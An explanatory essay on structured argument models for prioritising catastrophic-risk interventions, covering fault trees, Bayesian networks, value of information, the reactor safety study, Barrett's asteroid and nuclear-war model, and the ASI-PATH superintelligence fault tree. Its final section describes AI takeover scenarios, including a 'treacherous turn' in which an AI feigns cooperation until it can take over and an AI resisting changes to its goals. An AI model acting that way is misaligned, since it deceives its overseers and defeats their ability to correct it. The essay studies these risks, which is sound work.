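# Structured argument models for prioritising catastrophic-risk interventions

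## How an argument becomes a model that can rank interventions

A structured argument model is a way of estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Its builder divides the argument for the risk into smaller claims, states how those claims depend on one another, and gives each one a probability. Researchers have built such models for asteroid impacts, nuclear war, the loss of control over advanced AI, and cyber attacks that AI makes easier. The purpose is usually to help people with limited money find the intervention (anything people do to lower the probability or severity of a catastrophe) that achieves the most. Unlike a single number for the whole risk, a model that shows the parts of the risk might do this, because an intervention usually acts on one part.

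Most of the tools are older than the current worry about AI. Engineers developed some for missiles and nuclear reactors, and from the late 1970s on, computer scientists developed others to reason with uncertain evidence.

### From a sentence to a map

*Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, opens with the claim that bioengineering could lead to human extinction. The claim is hard to act on in this form because it leaves out the steps in between. Creating a pathogen does not automatically cause a pandemic, and most pandemics would not end in extinction. The essay therefore splits the claim into steps: researchers develop hazardous information, the information spreads, somebody uses it, people come to harm, civilisation collapses, and humanity never recovers. Interventions can then be matched to particular steps. For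 example, publication norms affect the spread of the information, and seed banks affect the chance of recovery after a collapse.

The result is an argument map, a diagram showing which claims bear on which, without numbers. It can still reveal flaws in a plan. For example, a pathogen may escape from the laboratory that made it, in which case restricting publication would not have helped. A catastrophe may kill everyone without a period of collapse, which would make seed banks useless. Convergence Analysis draws these shortcuts as extra arrows that bypass steps. It leaves out feedback, such as a near-disaster that makes later researchers more careful, and does not try to estimate anything.

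Mapping how claims connect before asking for probabilities makes use of what people judge well. In *Bayesian Networks* (1985), the computer scientist Judea Pearl observed that people quickly and reliably judge how a few related claims bear on each other, but struggle to judge how likely many claims are to all be true. He added that someone reluctant to put a number on a conditional probability will usually say without hesitation whether two claims are connected. These were observations about everyday reasoning, and Pearl reported no experiment to support them, but argument models rely heavily on them. If people were no better at judging the parts than the whole, there would be less reason to divide the argument.

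### From a map to a model

An argument model is an argument map whose claims have probabilities and rules for combining them. Before a claim can take a probability it has to be precise enough to turn out true or false, which in practice means adding a date and a threshold. A shortened version of the bioengineering argument could have three premises, that is, claims on which the conclusion rests:

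1. Within fifty years, a laboratory develops a pathogen capable of causing a global pandemic. Probability: 0.5.
2. If so, somebody outside the laboratory obtains the method and releases the pathogen. Probability: 0.4.
3. If so, the pandemic causes civilisation to collapse. Probability: 0.5.

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody should read them as estimates. Each is a parameter, meaning a number that the model takes as input. The "if so" in the second and third premises makes their numbers conditional probabilities: each is the probability of one claim on the assumption that others are true, which mathematicians write with a vertical bar. For a chain in which every premise must hold, the rule is to multiply:

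P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

The conditions matter because multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent can greatly understate a risk. If a reactor has two pumps and each fails once in 100 times, multiplying the figures gives a double failure once in 10,000 times. But if the same crew has maintained both pumps badly, one pump's failure makes the other's much more likely, perhaps one in two, and both fail once in 200 times. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, hired a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the Commission's successor, reports that the contractor's estimate was between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year.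 The Commission recognised that such figures were useless and attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents.

A chain covers one route to the catastrophe. When there are several, a fault tree can hold them all. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the failure and traces it back to its causes through logical gates. Under an AND gate the event happens only if all of the inputs happen, as in the chain above. Under an OR gate it happens if at least one of them does. For alternatives that are independent of one another, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the easiest thing to calculate is the chance that none of them happens, and then to subtract it from one:

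P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Suppose that the pathogen, once it exists, also has a 0.1 probability of escaping by accident and causing a collapse. The deliberate route, from the same starting point, has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the two routes are independent once the pathogen exists, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. Multiplying this by the 0.5 probability that the pathogen exists gives 0.14. The shared premise has to be applied once, after the routes are combined. Calculating each route from the beginning (0.10 and 0.05) and treating them as independent would give 0.145. That error is small, but it grows as more routes depend on the same premise.

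Leaving out the accident is the larger mistake, since it gives 0.10 instead of 0.14. Carlsmith similarly warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the product of the probabilities in his chain of premises about AI is a lower bound, because a catastrophe can happen even when some of the premises are false.

### Putting the interventions in

Fault trees have no natural place for decisions, but influence diagrams add decisions and their effects to a network of uncertain events. Howard and Matheson date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s in *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005). Fault trees and influence diagrams combine easily. For example, Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses a fault tree for the ways the catastrophe could happen and represents each possible intervention as a decision node.

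A Bayesian network is the more general structure underneath. It is a directed graph without loops in which each variable has a probability conditional on the variables that point to it, its "parents". The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of those conditional probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The chain formula is a special case of a Bayesian network, which also gives a clear account of what it means to intervene. Pearl's later encyclopedia entry, *Bayesian Networks* (2011, written in 1997), uses the example of a garden path. The season affects both the rain and whether a sprinkler is on, and both of these affect whether the path gets wet. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but not if they turned it on themselves. To calculate the effect of turning it on, the analyst deletes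 the arrow from season to sprinkler, fixes the sprinkler at "on", and leaves every other factor in the product unchanged.

The same problem arises when estimating an intervention's effect from observation. If laboratories with strict security lose fewer pathogens, this may be because careful laboratories choose strict security. A model for ranking interventions needs an estimate of what would happen if a careless laboratory had to adopt strict security.

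Suppose a funder is considering two interventions against the three-premise chain, leaving the accident aside. Intervention A is a programme to keep dangerous methods out of circulation. It costs 20 million dollars and lowers the probability of the second premise from 0.4 to 0.3. Intervention B steers research money away from such pathogens. It costs 10 million dollars and lowers the probability of the first premise from 0.5 to 0.4.

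| Option | Cost | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Risk | Risk removed | Removed per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.100 | – | – |
| A | $20 million | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| B | $10 million | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.0200 |
| Both | $30 million | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.0133 |

A removes more risk, but B removes more risk per dollar, so which is better depends on what else the money could do. If the funder has 20 million dollars and no other use for it, A is better. If the 10 million left over after funding B could remove more than another 0.005 of risk elsewhere, B is better. Together, the two remove 0.040 (last row), which is less than the sum of their separate effects because each leaves less risk for the other to remove.

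With the accident route back in the map, the risk without either intervention is 0.14. A does nothing about accidents, so it reduces the risk to 0.1175. B prevents some of the pathogens from ever existing, so it acts on both routes and reduces the risk to 0.112. B is now ahead on both measures because the map changed, with no change to the estimates of either intervention.

The inputs are uncertain too, and two common ways of dealing with this are Monte Carlo simulation and sensitivity analysis. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their distributions, and the analyst looks at the spread of the results. Suppose the first and third premises could each lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. If the draws are independent and all values in those ranges are equally likely, the average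 risk along the chain is still 0.10, but single runs can give anything from 0.018 to 0.294. Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs to see how much the output, or the preferred decision, changes. In the simple chain, A removes more risk than B only if it brings the second premise below 0.32. The estimate was 0.3, so the order would reverse if A worked slightly less well than expected.

### Estimating, ranking and choosing what to study

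People want three results from a model like this: the total risk, a ranking of the interventions, and a list of questions worth researching. They often treat these as one. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give separate arguments for quantifying risk that roughly match the three results. Numbers make scenarios easier to compare, help identify the steps where protection should come first, and help set priorities for further assessment. The paper also warns that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise.

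The total risk is the hardest of the three to estimate, because every parameter must be about right and every important route must be in the model. Some decisions require it. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, gives the example of nuclear power in the institute's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*. Nuclear plants reduce climate risk but may increase the risk of nuclear war by spreading the means to make weapons. If no alternative avoids this trade-off, the decision whether to build a plant depends on the actual sizes of both effects. Economists who ask how much society should spend on AI safety similarly need an estimate of the total risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what a benevolent planner would pay to avoid extinction by AI, and conclude that even a low probability justifies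 large investments. Their conclusion holds even if the total is quite uncertain, but it does not indicate which safety project to fund.

Some of the parameters don't affect the ranking. If the probability of the third premise in the example is halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, the total risk falls from 0.10 to 0.05. A then removes 0.0125 and B removes 0.010, which is half of what each removed before, so their order stays the same. Two people could therefore disagree strongly about whether a pandemic would destroy civilisation and still agree on which of these two programmes to fund first.

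Choosing what to research depends on a different quantity, the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be if somebody resolves an uncertainty first. It is zero when no possible answer would change the decision. For a funder who is certain to fund either A or B, a study of the third premise has no value, however uncertain that premise is. A pilot of A could be very valuable, because a result slightly worse than expected would put B ahead of A.

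A crux is a claim that would substantially change someone's conclusion if they learned whether it was true. Whether a claim is a crux depends on the conclusion. The third premise is a crux for the size of the risk, which would rise to 0.20 if the premise were certainly true and fall to zero if it were certainly false. The first premise matters more for the choice between A and B, because B would have nothing left to prevent if a laboratory already had such a pathogen.

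### The reactor study, and catastrophes without precedent

The history of nuclear safety shows the same separation in practice. In 1953 a statistician at the Hanford plutonium works proposed treating a reactor disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. General Electric, which ran the site, found within eight months that it could not get realistic probabilities that way. Bartel credits the idea's revival to the fault tree, which nuclear firms adopted from the Minuteman missile programme in the 1960s.

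The first large application was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took about sixty people three years and cost about four million dollars. The study said the risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured", because commercial reactors of the type it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. It defined thousands of accident paths using event trees, which start from an initial fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. Fault trees gave the probability that each safety system would fail. The inputs were records of failures in pumps, pipes and valves and of errors by operators and maintenance crews. The study estimated that each reactor would have a core melt about once in 20,000 years.

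In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The Commission accepted the criticism and declared in its *Statement on Risk Assessment* (1979) that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It also told its staff to keep using the parts of the study where the data were adequate, and supported wider use of the method.

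Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted after a small loss of coolant. The study had found that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought, at a time when most safety work focused on large ones. It had missed the particular sequence, in which operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed. So the study was useful for deciding where to look, even though its total was in doubt and its list of accidents was incomplete.

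These methods are harder to apply to an unprecedented catastrophe than to a reactor, only partly because there are no past cases. The reactor study had no past core melts to count either, but it had records for the reactor's parts. Nobody has comparable records for the claim that a pandemic would bring down civilisation. Baum points out in the GCRI essay that near misses are of limited help, because they provide evidence about the probability of getting partway to a catastrophe but little about the probability of going the rest of the way.

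The other difficulty is listing the routes to catastrophe. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, analysts conceded that they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence, but they could at least reason that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, and work backwards from there. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly specify in advance how a system might fail. According to the paper, this assumption fits AI systems poorly because they work in open-ended settings and nobody can fully inspect how they reach a decision.

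Where records are missing, modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Touzet and colleagues recommend formal protocols, calibration training and varied panels to limit individual bias. Practice is less formal for the largest AI risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method behind published probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI. Each reflects one person's judgement of questions such as how soon powerful systems will arrive and how hard it will be to make them safe.

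## Asteroids, comets and nuclear war: what research is worth

A funder who is unsure which intervention works best can pay for research before choosing. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) works out how much such research is worth. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that could badly damage or destroy civilisation worldwide.

His example compares two interventions. The first is a programme to track near-earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth) and deflect any on course to hit it. It costs 250 million dollars a year for thirty years, or 7.5 billion dollars in total. The second is a food stockpile that could feed everyone for a year if dust or smoke blocked the sun and harvests failed. Barrett prices the food at about 70 cents per person per day, which is what the world's poorest people spend on it. For seven billion people,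 the stockpile would cost roughly 1,800 billion dollars.

### The model and its inputs

Barrett's fault tree has a global catastrophe at the top, and an OR gate below it joins the events that could cause one. He quantifies three of them: impacts by visible near-earth objects, impacts by Damocloids, and nuclear war. Damocloids are dark, comet-like objects that telescopes may not detect until they are heading for Earth. The two interventions are decision nodes, with arrows to the events they affect. Tracking affects only impacts by visible objects, while stockpiling affects all three events, since any of them could ruin harvests.

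A food stockpile lowers the probability of a catastrophe without making an impact or a war less likely. Barrett counts an event as a catastrophe only if the harm passes a threshold, and stored food would keep the harm from some events below it.

| Event | Annual probability of catastrophe | Average, per million years | Cut by tracking | Cut by stockpiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | 0.15 × 1 in 300,000, times a factor of 0.5 to 2 | 0.6 | 10–90% | 10–90% |
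| Damocloids | 0 to 4 × 1 in 300,000, times a factor of 0.5 to 2 | 8 | none | 10–90% |
| Nuclear war | 0 to 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 | 367 | none | 10–90% |

The first row starts from an estimate that an object at least one kilometre across hits Earth about once in 300,000 years. Barrett assumes that astronomers have found 85% of the visible ones and that none of these is a threat, so the risk from visible objects comes from the other 15%. For Damocloids he relies on the astronomer Bill Napier, who wrote that the hazard could be negligible or could more than double the risk from the objects we can see. Barrett calls his figure for nuclear war "extremely simple" and bases it loosely on earlier estimates. The 10–90% ranges are also assumptions. The low end for tracking reflects the worry that undiscovered objects may be the hardest to find.

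Barrett ran the model 10,000 times using Latin hypercube sampling, a kind of Monte Carlo simulation that spreads the draws evenly across each distribution. Each run produces one estimate of which intervention removes more risk per dollar.

### Valuing information without pricing lives

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn the true value of every uncertain input before choosing. If Vᵢ is the value of intervention i, and E stands for the expected value, then

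EVPI = E[max Vᵢ] − max E[Vᵢ]

The first term is the average result of learning the truth and then picking the best intervention, and the second is the average result of picking now.

Analysts usually measure V in money. Here that would mean putting a price on billions of lives, and Barrett notes that published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from 10 billion dollars to infinity. He therefore compares interventions by cost-effectiveness:

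CEᵢ = (p₀ − pᵢ) × X / cᵢ

In this formula, p₀ is the annual probability of a catastrophe if nobody does anything new, pᵢ is the probability with intervention i, cᵢ is the cost of the intervention, and X is the severity of a catastrophe. The model gives every catastrophe the same X, so X cancels out when two interventions are compared. Baum and Barrett (2018) caution in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* that real catastrophes differ in severity, and that it is debatable whether X cancels out if it is infinite.

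To get from cost-effectiveness to the value of research, Barrett asks how expensive the research could become before the funder would do just as well without it. Write b for the intervention that looks best before the research and a for the one that looks best afterwards. Let c be the cost of each and Δ the annual risk it removes (p₀ − p). The highest acceptable price for the research, w, is the one that makes the two choices equally cost-effective:

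Δ_b / c_b = Δ_a / (c_a + w)

Solving for w gives

w = c_b × (Δ_a / Δ_b) − c_a

The fraction Δ_a / Δ_b is how many times as much risk the funder removes by choosing after the research instead of before it. Multiplying it by c_b gives what the risk reduction from choosing after the research would have cost at the old intervention's rate. Subtracting c_a, the new intervention's actual cost, leaves w, the amount available for research. Barrett's "cost effectiveness-based" EVPI is the average of w over the simulation runs.

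In the previous section's pathogen example, programme B costs 10 million dollars and removes 0.020 of risk, while programme A costs 20 million and removes 0.025 on average, so B looks better per dollar. But suppose A has a 0.2 probability of working very well and removing 0.075, and a 0.8 probability of removing only 0.0125. If a study finds that A works very well, the funder switches to A, and w is 10 × (0.075 / 0.020) − 20 = 17.5 million dollars. Otherwise the funder stays with B and w is zero. The study is therefore worth up to 0.2 × 17.5 = 3.5 million dollars.

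Barrett writes that cheap research can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change the choice, if it reduces uncertainty enough. This is hard to accept, because measuring an intervention more precisely doesn't change how much risk anyone should expect it to remove.

Without a price on lives, the method can rank interventions, but it can't show whether the best one is worth funding or how it compares with spending on hospitals. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that society invests so little in preventing catastrophes partly because nobody has put the benefits in the monetary terms people use for other decisions. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues for the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments already use, on the grounds that preventing the deaths of people alive today would justify spending far more than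 they do now.

A rough value for a life is sometimes enough to judge whether preparing for a catastrophe is worthwhile. Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, studied preparations for making food without normal harvests, for example from wood waste or from bacteria that digest natural gas. They valued a life at anywhere from 3,000 to 3 million dollars. The range hardly mattered, because they estimated that planning, research and development would save lives for at most 400 dollars each.

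### Why nuclear war reverses the ranking

Barrett ran his example with nuclear war included and again with it left out.

| Scope | Tracking: risk removed per dollar | Stockpiling: risk removed per dollar | Probably best | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nuclear war | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Stockpiling (probability 0.8) | $2 billion |
| Without nuclear war | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Tracking (probability 0.999) | $400 million |

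The averages of his inputs are enough to explain the reversal. Stockpiling costs 240 times as much as tracking, so it has to remove 240 times as much risk to be equally cost-effective. If impacts are the only danger considered, it removes about 14 times as much, mainly because it also helps against Damocloids. With nuclear war included, it removes about 640 times as much. Tracking does nothing about war, so the amount of risk it removes stays the same.

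Leaving nuclear war out has the same effect on the ranking as assuming that a stockpile would be useless after one, which nobody would defend as an estimate. Because that assumption never appears as an input, a sensitivity analysis of the narrower model wouldn't reveal it. The 0.999 wouldn't reveal it either, since it is the probability that tracking is best if impacts are all that matters. The 400 million dollars also leaves out nuclear war. It is the value of learning everything about impacts and the two interventions, and a funder who did so would still choose tracking in 999 cases out of 1,000.

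People can easily adopt a narrow scope without deciding to. Barrett points out that some organisations, such as NASA's programme for near-earth objects, are responsible for one kind of catastrophe, while some philanthropic funders can consider many. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* found that most cost-benefit studies of global catastrophes also address one risk at a time. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that governments should consider all potential catastrophes at once.

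The wider scope is better because the food would be just as useful after a war whether or not the funder's remit covered wars. But it makes the ranking depend on the model's roughest input, the annual probability of nuclear war. With everything else at its average, stockpiling ranks above tracking only if that probability is above about 1.3 in 10,000. At Barrett's most likely value, 1 in 10,000, tracking is narrowly ahead. Stockpiling ranks higher overall because his distribution stretches up to 1 in 1,000, which raises the average to 3.7 in 10,000. Denkenberger and Pearce put the annual probability of an accidental full-scale nuclear war at roughly 20 in 10,000, which would leave tracking far behind.

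The choice of interventions matters as much as the choice of catastrophes. Barrett left out alternative foods because he thought their effectiveness was even more uncertain than a stockpile's, though he conceded they might be more cost-effective. A plan and a research programme for such foods would together cost $130 million at the upper ends of Denkenberger and Pearce's ranges. They would match the stockpile's risk reduction per dollar even if they removed slightly less than one part in 25,000 of the total risk in Barrett's model. Denkenberger and Pearce estimate that the plan and the research would raise the chance of the foods working from 0.1–1% to 3–30%. They were considering the loss of a tenth of the world's harvest, which isn't the same as a catastrophe in Barrett's sense, and their ranges are largely judgement. Even so, the comparison suggests that alternative foods could be more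 cost-effective than both of the options Barrett modelled.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

The two values of perfect information are less reliable than the ranking. In a run where the best intervention is the one the funder would have chosen anyway, w is zero, so the whole value comes from runs where the choice changes. When nuclear war is left out, the choice changes in about ten of the 10,000 runs. The average of 400 million dollars therefore depends on about ten very large values, and another set of random draws could give a noticeably different figure.

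The 2 billion dollar estimate depends on a questionable step in the derivation. In his appendix, Barrett divides the average risk removed by the average cost, but then replaces the result with the average of the quotients the program calculates for each run. He justifies this by saying that the operations are linear and that costs and risks are uncorrelated. But division isn't linear, and here the two calculations give very different answers. In the one-fifth of cases where tracking turns out to be better, the funder avoids spending almost 1,800 billion dollars on a stockpile that would have removed relatively little risk. With Barrett's inputs, using the quotient of the averages would put the value of perfect information at well over 100 billion dollars.

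Either figure would only be an upper bound on the value of research because, as Barrett says, real research won't remove all uncertainty. It is hard to imagine a study that would establish the annual probability of nuclear war, for example. His figures also cover every uncertain input at once, so they don't show which study to fund first. Forecasters have since approached this problem by estimating the value of individual questions.

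Barrett describes the example as "notional" and warns that it doesn't include the latest surveys of near-earth objects. One of its assumptions is easy to update. NASA counts 874 known near-earth asteroids larger than a kilometre and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, or about 5% of the total, whereas Barrett assumed 15%. With that change, tracking removes about a third as much risk per dollar as before. It is still more cost-effective than stockpiling when nuclear war is left out, but falls further behind when nuclear war is included.

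The yes-or-no threshold for a catastrophe is harder to set. Barrett acknowledges that people disagree about where it should lie and that nobody knows how much damage civilisation could absorb. His figures count every impact by an object at least a kilometre across and none by smaller objects. Baum and Barrett describe a 2016 study by Reinhardt and colleagues, who defined a "cataclysmic" impact as one that releases at least 200 megatons of energy and found that most of the risk came from asteroids between 300 metres and one kilometre across. By NASA's count, astronomers have found less than half of the asteroids larger than 140 metres, so a lower threshold would leave many more relevant asteroids to find and track. Baum and Barrett add that the effect of a 200-megaton impact on people is unclear, and that this effect matters more than the energy released.

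Barrett also treats the three events as independent unless the model links them, but they may not be. *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold* (Baum, 2018) points out that an asteroid exploding in the atmosphere could look like a nuclear attack. Tracking asteroids might therefore prevent some wars as well.

Barrett also simplifies by assuming that the funder buys whatever removes the most risk per dollar, at any total cost, but few funders could spend 1,800 billion dollars on food. Baum and Barrett treat the choice as a knapsack problem, which means finding the set of interventions that removes the most risk within a fixed budget. Several small purchases may then remove more risk than one large one. A ranking by cost-effectiveness can also favour an intervention that removes very little risk in total. With nuclear war left out, tracking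 clearly ranks first, yet it removes only about 3.5% of the impact risk in the model, because most of that risk comes from Damocloids.

For real decisions, Barrett recommends starting with a broad, shallow model of many catastrophes and interventions, using rough ranges, and then using the value of information to decide which parts to refine. GCRI, the institute he founded with Baum, has since become more cautious. In its essay on risk analysis, Baum writes that formally working out which analyses to do "adds an extra layer of complexity", and suggests trying a small analysis first to see whether a larger one would be worth the time.

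## Two experts' views of superintelligence in one fault tree

In his asteroid example, Barrett gave each uncertain input a range. A range is less helpful when experts disagree because they hold opposing theories, since it doesn't show which theory leads to which number. Barrett, Baum and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried a different approach for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in a wide range of areas. They built a single fault tree that includes the views of two thinkers who disagree about how dangerous it would be.

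### The tree and its interventions

Barrett and Baum introduced the tree, called ASI-PATH, in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. It covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. In a process called takeoff, each version creates a more capable one until a superintelligence has enough power to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage". The superintelligence then uses its power in a way that causes a global catastrophe.

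An AND gate at the top joins two branches, and each branch has three conditions that must all hold.

| Branch | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gains a decisive advantage | Takeoff to superintelligence is possible | P₁ |
| | Somebody creates a seed AI that takes off | P₂ |
| | Containment fails | P₃ |
| The AI's actions are unsafe | People fail to give it safe goals | P₄ |
| | It fails to give itself safe goals | P₅ |
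| | Nobody deters it from acting on unsafe goals | P₆ |

Barrett and Baum break three of these conditions down further. A seed AI could come from a new design, a digital copy of a human brain, or some other source, so an OR gate joins those routes. Containment has two barriers, limits on takeoff and restraints on the finished superintelligence. The paper describes the gate joining these barriers with an "or" in one sentence and an "and" in the next. If each barrier independently had a 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 25% of the time under AND and 75% under OR. AND fits the rest of the model better, because a seed AI that never takes off doesn't gain a decisive advantage.

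Barrett and Baum were unsure which gate to use for safe goals. Developers could build safety measures into the seed AI before launch, or guide its goals during takeoff. If either is enough, both must fail before the goals are unsafe, which calls for an AND gate. If both are necessary, a failure of either makes the goals unsafe, which calls for an OR gate. The diagram marks this gate "AND/OR?", and the paper suggests giving each possibility a probability.

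The five interventions attach low in the tree. Review boards for risky research act on each type of seed AI project, and on the chance that a project uses no containment. Enhancing human abilities, for example with brain-computer interfaces, acts only on slow takeoffs, because a fast one would leave even enhanced people no time to respond. Confinement (restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software) and enforcement (other AIs restraining it) both act on the chance that the AI escapes. Encouraging safety research acts on thirty ways of failing to make the AI's goals safe, one for each combination of three approaches, five kinds of failure, and two periods (before and during takeoff).

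Review boards, human enhancement and safety research each have several arrows, because each may work better in some parts of the tree than in others. A review board might stop a large project with its own laboratory but miss an AI that emerges from networks already in use. Barrett and Baum didn't estimate any of these effects or the six probabilities.

### What Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about

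*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigns values to P₃, P₄ and P₅ using the arguments of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Bostrom's 2014 book presented superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads an open-source project to build general intelligence, reviewed the book in *Superintelligence* (2015). He agreed that superintelligence is very likely possible and that self-improving machines are a likely route to it, but he thought Bostrom had shown only that a catastrophe could happen, not that it was likely.

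On containment, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people could tell that an AI had the wrong values. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI realises that people would reprogram it if they knew its goals, so it cooperates until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel replied in an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, that an AI with limited computing resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, since a "web of lies" quickly becomes complicated. Baum and colleagues infer that an AI with bad values would give itself away before it learned to deceive, which they call the "sordid stumble". They set P₃ at 0.6 for Bostrom and 0.5 for Goertzel. The gap is small because containment also depends on other factors, such as the speed of takeoff.

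Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone wouldn't make an AI humane. In his book he added that it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count grains of sand than one with human-like values. Goertzel accepts that such combinations may be possible in principle, but points out that people will build and teach an AI rather than pick one at random from all possible minds. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he argues that an AI which learns human values through interaction as its intelligence grows will probably adopt them genuinely.

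Baum and colleagues set P₄ at 0.9 for Bostrom and 0.4 for Goertzel, using two claims from Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). The "difficulty thesis" is that instilling human values in an AI is so hard that people may fail even with strong precautions. The "weak difficulty thesis" is only that these values are harder to learn than most concepts, so an AI might internalise the wrong ones. Sotala moved to the weak version after seeing learning algorithms pick up much of the world's complexity as a side effect of simple tasks, such as judging whether an English sentence is valid. He still thought an AI might become powerful before its teachers had finished, or apply what it had learned in ways most people would reject. A 0.4 chance of failure is a plausible reading of that position.

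If people fail, the AI might still end up with safe goals on its own. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely, because an AI is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, which gives it a reason to resist changes to them. Goertzel doubts this would hold for AIs in competition, since those free to build very different successors could outdo those that preserved their goals. He also suspects that nearly all superintelligent minds would converge on a few universal values, such as joy, growth and choice. P₅ is 0.95 for Bostrom and 0.5 for Goertzel.

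Of the six numbers, the 0.5 attributed to Goertzel for P₅ is the weakest account of what an expert believes. He mentioned universal values only in passing, and warned that they could include value systems we would find abhorrent. In a later debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AI with a bad start would become compassionate. P₅ covers exactly that case, because it matters only when people have already failed to provide safe goals.

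### Weighting the two experts

For each parameter, Baum and colleagues take a weighted average of the two values. If W is the weight on Bostrom's position, B his value and G Goertzel's,

Pₙ = Wₙ × Bₙ + (1 − Wₙ) × Gₙ

The weights differ between parameters, so an analyst can, like Baum and colleagues, side with Goertzel on containment and with Bostrom on whether AIs keep their goals.

| Parameter | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted average |
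|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₃: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P₄: people fail to give safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P₅: AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

They favoured Goertzel on containment partly because the AI of 2017 could learn to recognise faces but was far from being able to outwit people with elaborate lies. That argument needs revisiting now that AI systems hold conversations and write software. They favoured Bostrom on whether AIs keep their goals, because they saw no reason for AIs with different designs and experiences to end up with the same values.

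With the other three parameters set to 1, the probability of catastrophe is the product of P₃, P₄ and P₅:

- Bostrom's values: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51
- Goertzel's values: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10
- Baum and colleagues' weights: 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.25
- Equal weights: 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 ≈ 0.26

The last two results are close only by coincidence. Compared with equal weights, Baum and colleagues' weights lower P₃ and P₄ and raise P₅, and the changes nearly cancel out.

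Averaging the two men's estimates for each parameter with equal weights gives 0.26, while averaging their conclusions, 0.51 and 0.10, gives about 0.31. The first method allows for mixtures, such as Bostrom being right about deception and Goertzel about teaching values, and treats being right on one question as independent of being right on another. But the questions may be linked. If intelligence and good values tend to develop together, as Goertzel believes, that would be evidence for his side on both P₄ and P₅. The more strongly the questions are linked, the closer the answer should be to 0.31.

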